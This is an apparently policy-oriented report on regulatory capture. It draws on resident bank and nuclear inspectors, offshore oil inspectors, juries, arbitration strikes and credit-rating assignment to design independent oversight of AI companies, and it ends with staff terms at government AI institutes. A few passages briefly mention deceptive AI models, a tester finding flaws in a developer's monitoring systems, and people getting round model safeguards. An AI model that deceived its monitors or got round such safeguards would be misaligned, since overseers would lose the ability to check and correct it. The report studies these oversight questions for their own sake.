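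## Resident inspectors at banks, nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms

Some US agencies station inspectors full-time at the companies they oversee. These inspectors eat in the company's cafeteria and may live next door to its staff, so if familiarity makes overseers lenient, it should make these inspectors lenient. Several official investigations describe how such inspectors behaved and who or what was at fault when they missed or excused a problem.

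### Bank examiners in New York

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees many of the country's largest banks, and before the 2008 crisis some of its supervisors had offices inside them. Beim (2014), a former professor at Columbia Business School, told the Senate that the New York Fed's president asked him in 2009 to study systemic risk. The resulting report was largely about the New York Fed's own culture.

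Supervisors with desks inside the banks noticed problems but often did nothing about them, according to Credit Union Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). Beim put much of the blame on managers. Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that layers of vetting watered down findings, and that examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Examiners also said it was demoralizing when a bank complained about them and senior managers failed to back them. Some of the people Beim interviewed attributed the deference to examiners' lack of seniority and training.

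Techdirt's *How The Federal Reserve's Own Culture Lets Wall Street Get Away With Anything* (2014) quotes one supervisor as saying, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." If that is even roughly right, rotating examiners every few years would come much too late. A newcomer who picks up deference from colleagues in the first month will pick it up again at the next bank.

The research on job prospects suggested that having several people make a judgment is safer than having one. In New York, though, involving several people seems to have weakened the findings. The difference may be that they all answered to the same managers and had to reach a consensus, so anyone who wanted a softer finding could hold out for one.

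Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011, after Beim's report, and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's requirements. Techdirt reports that her boss insisted she remove this conclusion from her report, and that the New York Fed fired her soon afterwards. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio program This American Life made public in 2014. In one recording, made after a meeting with Goldman about a deal, a colleague worries that tough questions might discourage the bank from telling the Fed about such deals in future, a dependence on the company for information that no staffing rule removes.

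The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, and Goldman has said that it did have a policy. A court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whether her finding was correct. The recordings come from one examiner, who chose when to record. Still, Segarra had been at the New York Fed for only about seven months when it fired her, so she was the kind of newcomer that rotation is meant to bring in. She reached a critical conclusion, but a manager could still overrule it.

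In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Fed's supervision of large banks. Its report, *Large Bank Supervision*, treats capture as a risk that the Fed should manage like any other, and criticises the Fed's Board of Governors for not having finished its framework for doing so. An agency can have sensible rules on independence for years without anyone checking whether they are followed, and GAO's main complaint was that the Fed had poorly implemented policies it already had.

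### Moving examiners out of the banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another US bank regulator, has stationed examiners at large banks since 1986. After the crisis and some large losses at banks, its head asked a small team of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, and a former International Monetary Fund official, to review its work. Their 2013 report criticised the OCC for sometimes waiting too long to act while seeking consensus with other regulators, according to American Banker's *OCC Slow to Address Risks Posed by Large Banks*.

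The reviewers recommended regular rotation and a shared office, away from the banks, for examiners assigned to different banks. An examiner in a shared office can still visit the bank every day, but has lunch with other examiners and hears how other banks handle the same problem. This is a modest form of social embedding that, unlike rotation, keeps the examiner's knowledge of the bank in use. The reviewers also suggested, according to a summary from OCC (2013), that specialists work on several banks for shorter periods, partly because the agency had too few specialists.

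The OCC agreed to rotate its large-bank examiners every five years, but only in cities with more than one large bank, according to its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014). This spares examiners from having to move, but it excludes an examiner at the only large bank in a city, who may need rotation most because they have fewer colleagues at other banks to talk to. John Fiechter, who led the review, acknowledged in American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* that shared offices would also be difficult in some parts of the country. The OCC did announce that it would reduce the number of examiners on site, according to Compliance Week's *OCC pushes forward with new approach to bank supervision*.

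Three years later, the review team returned and judged that supervision had become more effective, although the OCC had carried out some recommendations more fully than others (OCC, 2016). This is weak evidence for rotation or shared offices, because the reviewers were assessing their own advice and many other things about bank supervision had changed since 2013.

Their recommendation that the OCC pass its most important decisions up to a senior committee is in tension with Beim's findings. Committee review protects against an examiner who has grown too fond of a bank, but also gives senior officials one more chance to soften what a tough examiner found. Which danger is greater depends on whether the agency's examiners or its managers are closer to the banks.

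### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978. Before that, inspectors traveled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at plants, much of it reading records, according to GAO's 1983 report *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*. Resident inspectors could watch the work itself. Congress worried that they might lose their objectivity, and the NRC limited their stay at a plant to three years. It has since changed the limit five times.

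| Year of change | Longest normal stay at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 5 years | High moving costs and staff turnover; no sign that objectivity had suffered |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | GAO's warning that forced moves would drive out experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for other offices |
| 1998 | 7 years | Budget |
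| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling posts |

Only the 1988 change was meant to make inspectors more independent. The move to seven years grew out of a proposal to save $1.75 million by suspending relocations for two years. The Commission gave "the realities of the budget situation" as the reason for its decision (Hoyle, 1998, *Staff Requirements*).

In 1983, GAO argued against a fixed limit mostly on grounds of expertise. Residents said they needed one to two years to get to know a plant because American plants had no standard design. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in faults that had looked isolated, and that these patterns pointed to deeper problems. Moving would also cost each resident an average of $7,700 in unreimbursed expenses. When the NRC began ordering regional inspectors to move to plants, annual losses of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5%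 to 17%. This is only indirect evidence about rotation, because these inspectors were leaving a regional office for a remote plant, and the NRC had not yet forced any resident to move from one plant to another.

On objectivity, GAO relied on the NRC not having found a significant problem, but acknowledged that the NRC's ways of testing for one were limited. Canada's regulator had not identified any cases either, although it had kept two residents at each plant for about 20 years without rotating them. The absence of identified cases is weak evidence of objectivity if an agency does little to look for them.

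The five-year limit may have had little direct effect on most inspectors. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, reported that residents had been at their current plant for an average of 1.4 years and senior residents for 2.1. If everyone had stayed the full five years, with moves spread evenly, the average would have been 2.5. By GAO's estimate, the average resident had barely finished learning the plant. In fiscal year 1997 the program lost 39 of about 175 inspectors, twice the rate of three years earlier. Of these, 22 took other jobs at the NRC and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire.

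Callan nevertheless wrote that the five-year policy appeared to have helped inspectors stay objective, though the paper does not measure objectivity. An AI oversight body considering a term limit should first find out how long its evaluators stay without one. If most leave after two years, a five-year limit will do little to prevent familiarity, but may still put off applicants who don't want to be forced to move.

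### Why the posts are hard to fill

Resident inspectors have to live near a plant that may be far from any city, then move away when their children have settled in at school. NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson cited forced moves as a reason for supporting the ten-year limit (Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The NRC offers one-off relocation payments of up to 50% of an inspector's annual pay at some sites, according to an NRC job advertisement.

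The experience of other agencies suggests that a longer tour limit will help only somewhat to fill posts. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison by the agency's staff, looked at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites and has ten resident inspectors. The board dropped its tour limit in 2022 because it considered keeping posts filled more important than any concern about objectivity, but it still had to advertise some posts several times. The Department of Energy has no limit for its equivalent staff, most of whom spend their whole careers at one site, and it too has struggled to fill all its positions.

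The NRC's slow hiring is probably part of the problem. The agency took an average of 148 days to hire someone in 2023, against a federal target of 80, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025). Aird's *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, an improvement on earlier years.

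When the Commission approved the ten-year limit, it told staff to assess later how the change had affected recruitment and retention (Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*). It did not ask them to check whether inspectors in their ninth year find fewer problems than those in their second. The NRC has 119 residents at 57 locations and publishes its inspection findings, so it could at least compare the findings of new and long-serving inspectors at similar plants. Without that comparison, it may well judge the longer limit a success because more posts are filled, even if inspections get worse.

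The rules on returning to a plant have also loosened and then tightened. A 2024 revision let managers give an inspector a second tour at the same plant, even immediately after the first, while a separate rule still set a maximum of seven years. Someone then complained about an inspector who had completed a tour at one plant, worked for several years as an NRC engineer on matters involving its owner, and become a resident at the owner's neighboring plant. The inspector general found that managers had followed the rules but that the rules were inconsistent. NRC (2026), issued in June, normally lets an inspector return only after at least four years in other assignments and requires the regional head to document the reasons. A replacement may also overlap with the incumbent for up to a year.

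### Living next door to the plant

The NRC fact sheet *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) says that the agency discourages residents from social activities that involve plant employees and requires them to disclose existing relationships with plant staff. Avoiding plant employees altogether would be difficult in a small town, and the detailed rules allow some contact. Under the NRC's *Conduct of Employees* (2025), inspectors may not attend company parties or picnics as guests or rent a house from the company. But they may join the plant's coffee club and credit union, pay for lunch in its cafeteria, coach a youth team and worship alongside its employees. An inspector may also check a neighbor's routine work, but should first ask a manager or the agency's lawyers if the matter is an allegation or a critical evaluation.

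These rules prevent obligations better than they prevent friendship. It is easy to check whether an inspector went to the company picnic, but harder to tell whether the inspector has come to see the plant's problems as its managers do. The NRC relies mostly on supervisors to notice this. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* tells them to watch each inspector at work at least once a year, if practicable, and to record the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. They should consider, for instance, whether the inspector independently verifies what the company reports. Residents must also spend at least a week each year inspecting another plant. One resident told GAO in 1983 that seeing other plants helps because a rule may say that a plant must be clean, but inspectors need to compare plants to know how clean it should be.

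The same rules require senior NRC managers to ask the company for feedback on the agency's oversight of its plant. This can expose an inspector who is rude or wrong. The NRC's definition of objectivity excludes antagonism toward a company as well as partiality. But asking for feedback also gives the company a regular chance to complain about an inspector who is merely strict. Beim's examiners in New York described how discouraging it is when managers side with the company.

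In 2025 the NRC's measure of whether residents were getting experience elsewhere was rated red, the worst rating. Aird blames a government shutdown late in the year and expects the rating to recover. A 2026 decision could have a longer-lasting effect. NRC residents will take over some inspections that specialists from regional offices now carry out, and a team inspection of engineering will take place every three years instead of annually. Outside inspectors will therefore visit each plant less often, while residents are allowed to stay longer.

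### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the high-pressure water inside. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant, and the seven-year limit on their stay was already in force.

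GAO's 2004 investigation found that the residents knew of boric acid deposits on the vessel lid and of air filters clogged with boric acid, but did not realise how serious this could be, and so did not fully pass the information on. GAO described this as a failure of knowledge and communication, and did not accuse the residents of being too friendly with the company. More frequent rotation might have brought in someone who had seen similar corrosion elsewhere, or equally someone who knew the plant even less well. Better training on boric acid corrosion addresses the problem more directly than a longer or shorter tour.

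More senior officials made a different mistake. In 2001, after cracks had turned up at other plants, NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. The company wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC did so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the people who put the company's finances first worked at headquarters, so limiting how long resident inspectors stay at a plant would not have affected them.

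In a similar case with lower stakes, NRC managers met privately with industry representatives in August 2019. The representatives asked them to halt a series of experiments on electrical faults that can start fires in nuclear plants, and a manager did so the same day. The representatives had said that the test procedures were inadequate, but the NRC later ran the experiments under essentially the same procedures. The inspector general found that repeating the work had cost about $377,000, and that the managers had discussed technical details that NRC rules did not allow in such a meeting.

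### Gifts and old friends in Lake Charles

The Minerals Management Service (MMS) inspected offshore oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Its inspectors flew out from offices on shore, unlike bank examiners and nuclear residents, who worked on site full-time. In May 2010, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, the Interior Department's inspector general published a report on the MMS office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. The investigation had started before the explosion and did not concern that rig.

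Inspectors at Lake Charles had accepted meals, hunting and fishing trips and tickets to sports events from the companies they inspected. In 2005 some of them flew to a college football game in Atlanta on an oil company's plane. One inspector inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there, and reported no violations. Inspectors also allegedly let company staff fill in the inspection forms in pencil and then traced over the writing in ink. Investigators checked more than 500 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but could not tell whether anyone had falsified them.

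The office's manager said that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. The acting inspector general, Mary Kendall, wrote that many inspectors and company staff had known each other since childhood. Kendall worried most about how easily people moved between the companies and the agency.

Moving inspectors from one platform to another would have done little about this, because they had friends on all of them. Inspectors from another state would have lacked those friends, but also experience of the local platforms, and the NRC's difficulties suggest that few would have wanted the job. Later in 2010, the agency that replaced MMS instead required inspectors to report personal ties and ask to be taken off the affected inspections. It also barred inspectors who came from industry from inspecting a former employer for two years.

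Punishing people for taking gifts seems to have helped even before that. In early 2007, MMS fired a senior supervisor in New Orleans for accepting gifts, and the inspector general found that gift-taking at Lake Charles declined afterwards. The inspectors had the same friendships but thought they could get away with less. Some may have only become more discreet, but at least one behavior changed without moving anybody.

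### What investigators see after a failure

Rotation did not prevent failure in these cases. Davis-Besse had a limit on residents' tours, and at the New York Fed a newcomer's managers resisted her finding. But these cases don't show that rotation is useless, because official investigations usually begin with a failure. Suppose an agency rotates inspectors at 90 of its 100 sites, and two sites with rotation and two without it have serious accidents. The accident rate is about 2% with rotation and 20% without it, but someone who reads only the four accident reports will see rotation in half of them and may conclude that it makes no difference.

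Investigators rarely write about a resident inspector who stayed at one plant for nine years, got on well with everyone and still reported every fault, or about a lenient inspector whose plant happened to be safe. Canada's 20 years without rotation are one of the few uneventful cases on record, and the only evidence that they went well is the regulator's own account. Bank supervision provides better evidence because state and federal examiners alternate, so researchers can compare their ratings whether or not the bank fails.

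Hindsight also makes the reports less reliable. Once workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, a clogged filter was easy to recognize as a warning. Investigators did not count how many filters clogged at other plants for harmless reasons, so it is hard to know how alarmed a competent inspector should have been at the time.

Investigators blamed superiors in New York and at NRC headquarters, but that conclusion also needs some caution. Beim relied on interviews, and staff who have just lived through a financial crisis have a reason to say their bosses held them back. Managers also have to reject some findings, because inspectors make mistakes. But outsiders usually can't tell a correction from a cover-up, since both leave only the final version of the report. In Segarra's case, the public learned about the argument over one sentence because she had carried a hidden recorder.

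An oversight body could keep that evidence openly. It would keep the inspector's original finding on file and require any manager who changed it to sign the change and give a reason. Someone outside the chain of command could then review a sample of the changes each year, including those at companies where nothing had gone wrong. If managers soften findings about one company more often than findings about others, the pattern would appear in the file, even if inspectors rotate too often to notice it.

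## Juries and other bodies chosen by lot

Someone has to appoint any outsider who reviews managers' changes to inspectors' findings. An agency head could pick someone lenient, and a company could lobby a minister to do the same. Courts have long avoided this problem by drawing jurors by lot.

When decision-makers are chosen by lot, a company can't befriend them in advance because it doesn't know who they will be, and it has little time to do so once they are chosen. Someone who serves for a week and then goes back to nursing or plumbing also has no career in the industry to protect. Bagg adds in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* that officials tend to share blind spots because they move in the same circles, and that ordinary people are less likely to have them.

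Choosing members by lot stops a minister from appointing a friend, but it also doesn't favor people who understand the subject. How much this matters depends on who is in the draw. A jury of lay people gives up expertise in return for independence. Random assignment of qualified people, such as the pollution auditors in Gujarat, keeps the expertise, but those people still have careers in the field.

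If three of ten qualified evaluators favor a particular company, a single evaluator drawn by lot will be one of those three 30% of the time. On a panel of three drawn by lot, they will hold a majority only about 18% of the time. But if six of the ten favor the company, they will hold a majority on the panel about 67% of the time, compared with a 60% chance that a single evaluator is one of the six. A lottery among experts therefore protects against capture when a few of the experts are captured, but not when most of them are.

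### How often juries and judges agree

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were hearing. In 3,576 criminal trials, judge and jury agreed 78% of the time. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison with 318 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, and found 75% agreement.

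That figure is less impressive than it looks, because judges and juries both favored conviction in most trials. In the later trials, the judges would have convicted in 81% and the juries convicted in 68%. (Both studies counted half of the deadlocked juries as convictions.) A judge and jury who convicted at those rates without looking at the evidence would still have agreed about 61% of the time. Actual agreement was a little over a third of the way from 61% to 100%.

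When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In 19% of the trials, the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted, and in 6% it convicted when the judge would have acquitted. Farrell and Givelber (2010), in *Liberation Reconsidered*, also describe juries as overwhelmingly the more lenient side. Jurors may demand stronger proof than judges do, but confusion could produce the same pattern, since confused jurors may follow the instruction to acquit when in doubt.

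There is little sign that judge and jury disagree more often in complicated cases, as they should if confusion were the cause. Agreement was 76% where the judge considered the evidence simple and 81% where the judge considered it moderately complex. It fell to 54% in the most complex cases, but there were only 13 of them. In the 16 cases that jurors themselves found most complex, agreement was 81%. In Kalven and Zeisel's civil cases, according to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judges and juries agreed in 79% of personal injury cases, and about as often in difficult cases as in easy ones.

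These studies can't show that juries are right, because the judge may be wrong. The judges also answered a hypothetical question, while the juries were deciding whether somebody went to prison. Few of the felony trials were very complex, so they show little about how jurors would handle a dispute over whether a monitoring system can detect a deceptive AI model. Bagg, citing the legal scholar Neil Vidmar, considers claims that jurors can't assess expert testimony "overstated at best".

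If lay panels do demand strong proof, their decisions will depend heavily on how the question is worded. A panel asked whether critics have proved a model dangerous will give the company the benefit of the doubt, but the company will be at a disadvantage if it has to prove that the model is safe enough.

### How the pool affects the verdict

A fair draw can still lead to unfair decisions if the pool it produces is unrepresentative. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) studied more than 700 felony cases in two Florida counties. According to Queen Mary University of London, where Hjalmarsson worked, lawyers chose six jurors and some alternates from a pool of typically 27 people. The pool's make-up varied by chance from day to day. When it was all white, juries convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When it included at least one Black person, the gap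 disappeared.

One person out of 27 would often not have ended up on the jury, so part of the effect may have come from how their presence changed the lawyers' other choices. Eisenberg and colleagues found no consistent effect of a jury's racial make-up on convictions. But their analysis did not account for the defendant's race, so it could have missed a bias against only some defendants.

Small panels can also be unrepresentative by chance. Suppose a fifth of adults have had an experience that bears on a decision about AI, such as losing work to it. A panel of six has a 26% chance of including none of them. The chance falls to 7% for a panel of twelve and 0.5% for a panel of 24. An organiser can reduce the problem by drawing members separately from different groups, but someone then has to decide which groups to use.

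Letting people decline to serve creates another bias, since those with strong feelings about AI are the most likely to accept. Bagg would make service compulsory for this reason. A company must also not be allowed to request a new panel after losing, or it could keep requesting them until it got a sympathetic one.

### When companies can strike names from the list

Many selection systems start with a lottery and then let the parties reject some of the names. Almost all American brokerage firms require customers to take disputes to arbitration instead of court. The industry's self-regulator, FINRA, draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike a limited number of them. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) examined about 5,000 such disputes from 1998 to 2019.

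Some arbitrators were consistently more favorable to the industry than others. An arbitrator one standard deviation more industry-friendly than average awarded customers 14 percentage points less of what they had claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000. Industry-friendly arbitrators were also 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. If both sides had known the arbitrators equally well, each would have struck the ones who favored its opponent, and those in the middle would have gotten the work.

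The likely reason is that brokerage firms go to arbitration repeatedly and reportedly keep private rankings of arbitrators, while most customers go only once. The firms' advantage grew with their experience and shrank when the customer hired a specialist lawyer. When the full random list was available, Egan and colleagues could compare arbitrators on the same list, so differences between cases can't explain the result.

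Strikes also affect arbitrators who are never struck. Arbitrators earn money only when the parties choose them, and only the firms know which arbitrators are generous to customers. Each arbitrator therefore has a reason to be slightly less generous than the others. If they cared only about income, they would all end up favoring the industry as much as possible. Real arbitrators also care about fairness, which limits this shift toward the industry but doesn't prevent it.

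Egan and colleagues estimate, using a model fitted to the data, that choosing arbitrators without input from either side would raise the average award by about $60,000, or 8% of the amount claimed. About 60% of this comes from the firms' skill in striking names, and the rest from the shift in the whole pool, which affects even well-informed customers. In the same model, doubling arbitrators' pay would lower awards by $45,000, because they would compete harder for the work. Giving each side more strikes would also hurt uninformed customers but help informed ones.

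These estimates come from a model, not a trial, but the problem would probably be worse in AI. Suppose a company and a public interest group can each strike three names from a list of ten evaluators. The company may have worked with most of the ten, while the group has met two. The evaluators will soon learn to worry more about the company's strikes. A safer rule would let either side object only to a specific conflict of interest and have someone else decide whether the objection is valid. If strikes are unavoidable, publishing each evaluator's past findings would at least reduce the company's advantage.

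### The rating board that the SEC did not create

Congress had a chance to end this kind of shopping altogether in the credit rating industry. A bank that creates a security from bundled loans normally chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Stein (2014) recalled in *Statement by Commissioner Kara M. Stein on Credit Rating Agencies* that agencies charged about $40,000 to $750,000 per rating. More than 90% of the top ratings they gave to securities backed by risky home loans in 2006 and 2007 were later cut to "junk". The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists shopping for favorable ratings among the possible causes of the inflated ratings.

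In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken that would have had a board overseen by the SEC assign an agency to give each such security its first rating, HousingWire reported. The board would have decided how to assign agencies, and could have used a lottery or rewarded agencies for past accuracy.

Dyess (2015), in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board*, attributes the amendment's removal from the final bill to an outcry from the rating industry. Congress instead told the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system by rule, but only as the SEC found "necessary or appropriate" (US Code, 2020). The SEC could also choose a different system if it thought that would serve the public better, according to Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*.

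The SEC's December 2012 report compared assignment with two alternatives. The law firm Orrick summarises the first as changing an existing program for sharing information with rival agencies, and the second as paying agencies in ways that encourage accuracy. The staff wanted more research before the SEC decided anything, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012).

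They recommended a public discussion, and the SEC held its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* in May 2013. The *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* included questions about the board's own conflicts of interest and whether judging agencies by their performance would interfere with their methods. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, argued that every way of paying for ratings, including this one, has conflicts. In August 2014 the SEC adopted rules to stop agencies' sales staff from influencing ratings. SEC commissioner Stein said that work on the basic conflicts in how agencies are paid was "far from complete".

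The SEC never tested assignment. Congress left the decision to the agency, the staff had unanswered questions, and the industry opposed the plan. A legislature that wants AI auditors assigned by lot should probably write the lottery and a start date into the law.

Some of the doubts were reasonable. Three agencies issue about 95% of ratings, so a lottery would have had few to draw from. An agency guaranteed a third of the work would have no reason to please banks, but also little reason to be accurate. Rewarding accuracy would fix that, but it can take years to find out whether a rating was right. Repeat tests could show much sooner whether an AI auditor's findings were right.

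Dyess also discusses a fund to help smaller agencies gain experience, and argues that banks would have to use the ratings they were assigned. Without a similar rule, an AI company that drew a strict auditor might hire a more lenient one and publicise that report instead. Dyess expects unintended consequences but concludes that the board was the best available way to break the conflict of interest.

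### Citizen juries as a check on officials

Bagg proposes using randomly chosen citizens to check particular decisions by officials, much as citizens chosen by lot in ancient Athens audited certain officeholders when they left power. Many supporters of sortition want randomly chosen citizens to write laws. Bagg thinks this would backfire because legislation has no fixed boundaries, so the citizens would need years of training, and whoever trained them and set their agenda would become a target for capture.

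A citizen oversight jury would meet for a few days or weeks and answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a regulator had favored a private company over a defined public interest. Advocates for each side would present the evidence. An outside group could request a jury, or the law could require one for every large decision, such as a merger or a defense contract above a certain value. The jury could overturn the decision or only send it for further review.

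Jurors would still depend on others for information. Bagg responds that openly partisan advocates are safer than supposedly neutral staff, because jurors know which side each advocate is on. This works less well if one side has much better experts. In a dispute about an AI model, the company's engineers know the system and the company's critics may never have seen it, so the jury could face the same imbalance as a customer in arbitration. The critics would need funding, and their experts would need access to the same evidence as the company's experts.

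Jurors' low competence matters less when the question is narrow, but someone has to write the question. Jurors asked "Is this model safe?" would end up relying on whichever expert seemed most confident, whereas "Did the agency give a technical reason for removing this finding?" is much easier to answer from documents.

The harder objection is that nobody can hold jurors to account. They can't lose an election or a promotion, which protects them from pressure but also removes a reason to take care. The Argentine loan officers became more honest when a successor was about to see their work, but jurors have no successor to see theirs. An oversight body could publish the panel's reasons and vote while keeping members' names secret, so that others could at least criticise a careless decision.

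Bagg worries most that juries would become another body that can block reform. A company could, for example, use a jury to delay a strict ruling. To prevent this, the law could let juries review only claims that an agency had been too lenient, while companies kept their usual right to appeal to the courts. The system would then be deliberately one-sided, which is easier to defend if the main danger is capture by industry than if regulators also tend to overreach.

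### Which AI decisions suit a lay panel

Lay people can't test a model. A jury drawn from the electoral roll would not have found the flaws that METR's tester found in Anthropic's monitoring systems. But some other decisions in AI oversight depend less on expertise.

| Decision | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone get round the model's safeguards? | Experts, assigned by lot if there are enough | It takes skill to find out |
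| How likely is serious harm? | Several experts, working separately | The estimate needs technical knowledge, and experts may differ |
| Is that risk acceptable, given the benefits? | A lay panel | Experts have no special authority over what risks the public should bear |
| Did a manager have a good reason to soften a finding? | A lay panel with a technical adviser | The panel can compare the two versions and the stated reason |
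| May a company remove a passage because it is confidential? | A lay panel | The question is narrow and has two clear sides |
| May it remove a passage because it would help attackers? | Experts with security clearance | Judging the danger takes expertise, and more readers mean more risk of a leak |

Estimating a risk is easily confused with deciding whether to accept it. If evaluators tell a panel only that a risk is "low", they have already made most of the decision. They should instead give the panel each expert's estimate, including the outliers. If one expert puts the chance of a serious incident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50, the panel needs to hear why they differ before it decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

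Disputes over redactions are probably the easiest cases to start with. A panel could read the passage in private, hear from the company and the evaluator, and decide within a day whether the company's reason for redacting it applies. Jurors could recognize that a supposed trade secret is only an embarrassing test result without understanding the whole model.

A company about to release a model will object to waiting several weeks for a jury. Keeping a panel on standby would shorten the wait, but it would also give the company time to find out who the members are. For urgent releases, the panel could instead review a random sample of decisions afterwards. This review could not prevent a bad release, but officials would know that strangers might later read the file.

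Before giving lay panels any power, an oversight body could test them using Kalven and Zeisel's method. It would give the same file to its own committee and to two separate panels, and compare the three answers. If the two panels often disagreed with each other, the result would depend too much on who was drawn. If they agreed with each other but were regularly stricter than the committee, someone should find out whether the panels had misunderstood the evidence or the committee had grown too close to the company.

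## Staff terms and career moves at government AI bodies

Government AI bodies publish a fair amount about whom they hire, but much less about where their staff go afterwards. Many of their posts are temporary, seemingly more for practical reasons than to guard against capture.

### How long appointments last

In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, advertised four technical posts lasting 12 to 24 months. They were open as fixed-term jobs, loans or secondments (temporary transfers from another employer). In November 2026, the institute's *Careers* page gave no standard contract length, though it mentioned secondments and consulting contracts.

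The US center, now called CAISSI and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has offered both permanent and temporary jobs. NIST's *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024) advertised a permanent post, and its *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025), two months later, advertised a temporary one. In February 2026, NIST advertised technical posts that it could extend for up to four years without a new competition. It could also put new staff on a one-year trial, after which they would lose the job unless the agency certified in writing that keeping them was in the public interest. By 30 September 2026, none of the center's teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*.

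The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, relies partly on contract staff. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications in July for about 40 posts. The contracts last one year at first, and the Commission can extend them to six years in total. The office also borrows officials from EU governments. The Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) offered one secondment for an initial year.

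A separate scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks. The experts started on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew any number of times. The chair and vice-chair can hold those positions for only two terms.

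The panel members' terms all end together, and anyone who replaces a dismissed expert serves only the rest of the term. The Commission will therefore decide every two years whether to keep each of the 60 experts. It also chooses which experts work on each task, after consulting the chair. If it wanted a mild opinion, it could in principle pick experts who were likely to give one, although members can prepare alerts on their own initiative. Choosing by lot among members with the right expertise would remove that discretion.

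Governments, not AI companies, decide whether to renew staff contracts at all these bodies, so renewable contracts expose staff more directly to political pressure than to capture by those companies. An AI Office employee who stays for six years on one-year contracts would face five renewal decisions.

### Why so many posts are temporary

British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which was too slow for the institute. The people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission can allow exceptions so that departments can quickly get rare skills "for a fixed period". The 2024 advertisement was labelled "Temporary (not fair and open)", so the term was apparently short because the institute skipped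 the competition. The commission later let the institute hire small groups of specialists under a single approval, as long as it kept to agreed types of role and interview.

The budget is the main constraint in Brussels. The 40 AI Office posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its 2028 to 2034 spending plan, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

Rob Reich recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that Congress never authorised or funded the US institute, so it ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was roughly its fifth employee when he joined in April 2024. By that summer it had only 20 to 25 people.

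Reich said one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford lent him to the institute during his sabbatical, under a law that lets universities and foundations pay for people who become full-time federal employees. He left on 17 January 2025, after nine months, because he wanted to use the rest of the sabbatical for other projects and was unsure about the institute's future. In a dataset, this would look like a short term without renewal, but nobody had set its length to protect his independence.

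The arrangement may still have protected the agency, because Reich had a professorship to go back to and so had no need to impress an AI company. But a lent employee may feel loyal to whoever pays the salary. A foundation with strong views about AI, or a donor who owns shares in an AI company, could gain influence by paying for staff. An agency that accepts lent staff should at least publish who pays them.

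A government trying to prevent capture would probably have ruled out renewing these contracts, or had an independent panel decide on renewals, and specified where staff could work afterwards. The British and American advertisements and the EU's call include none of these terms.

### Rules on shares and later jobs

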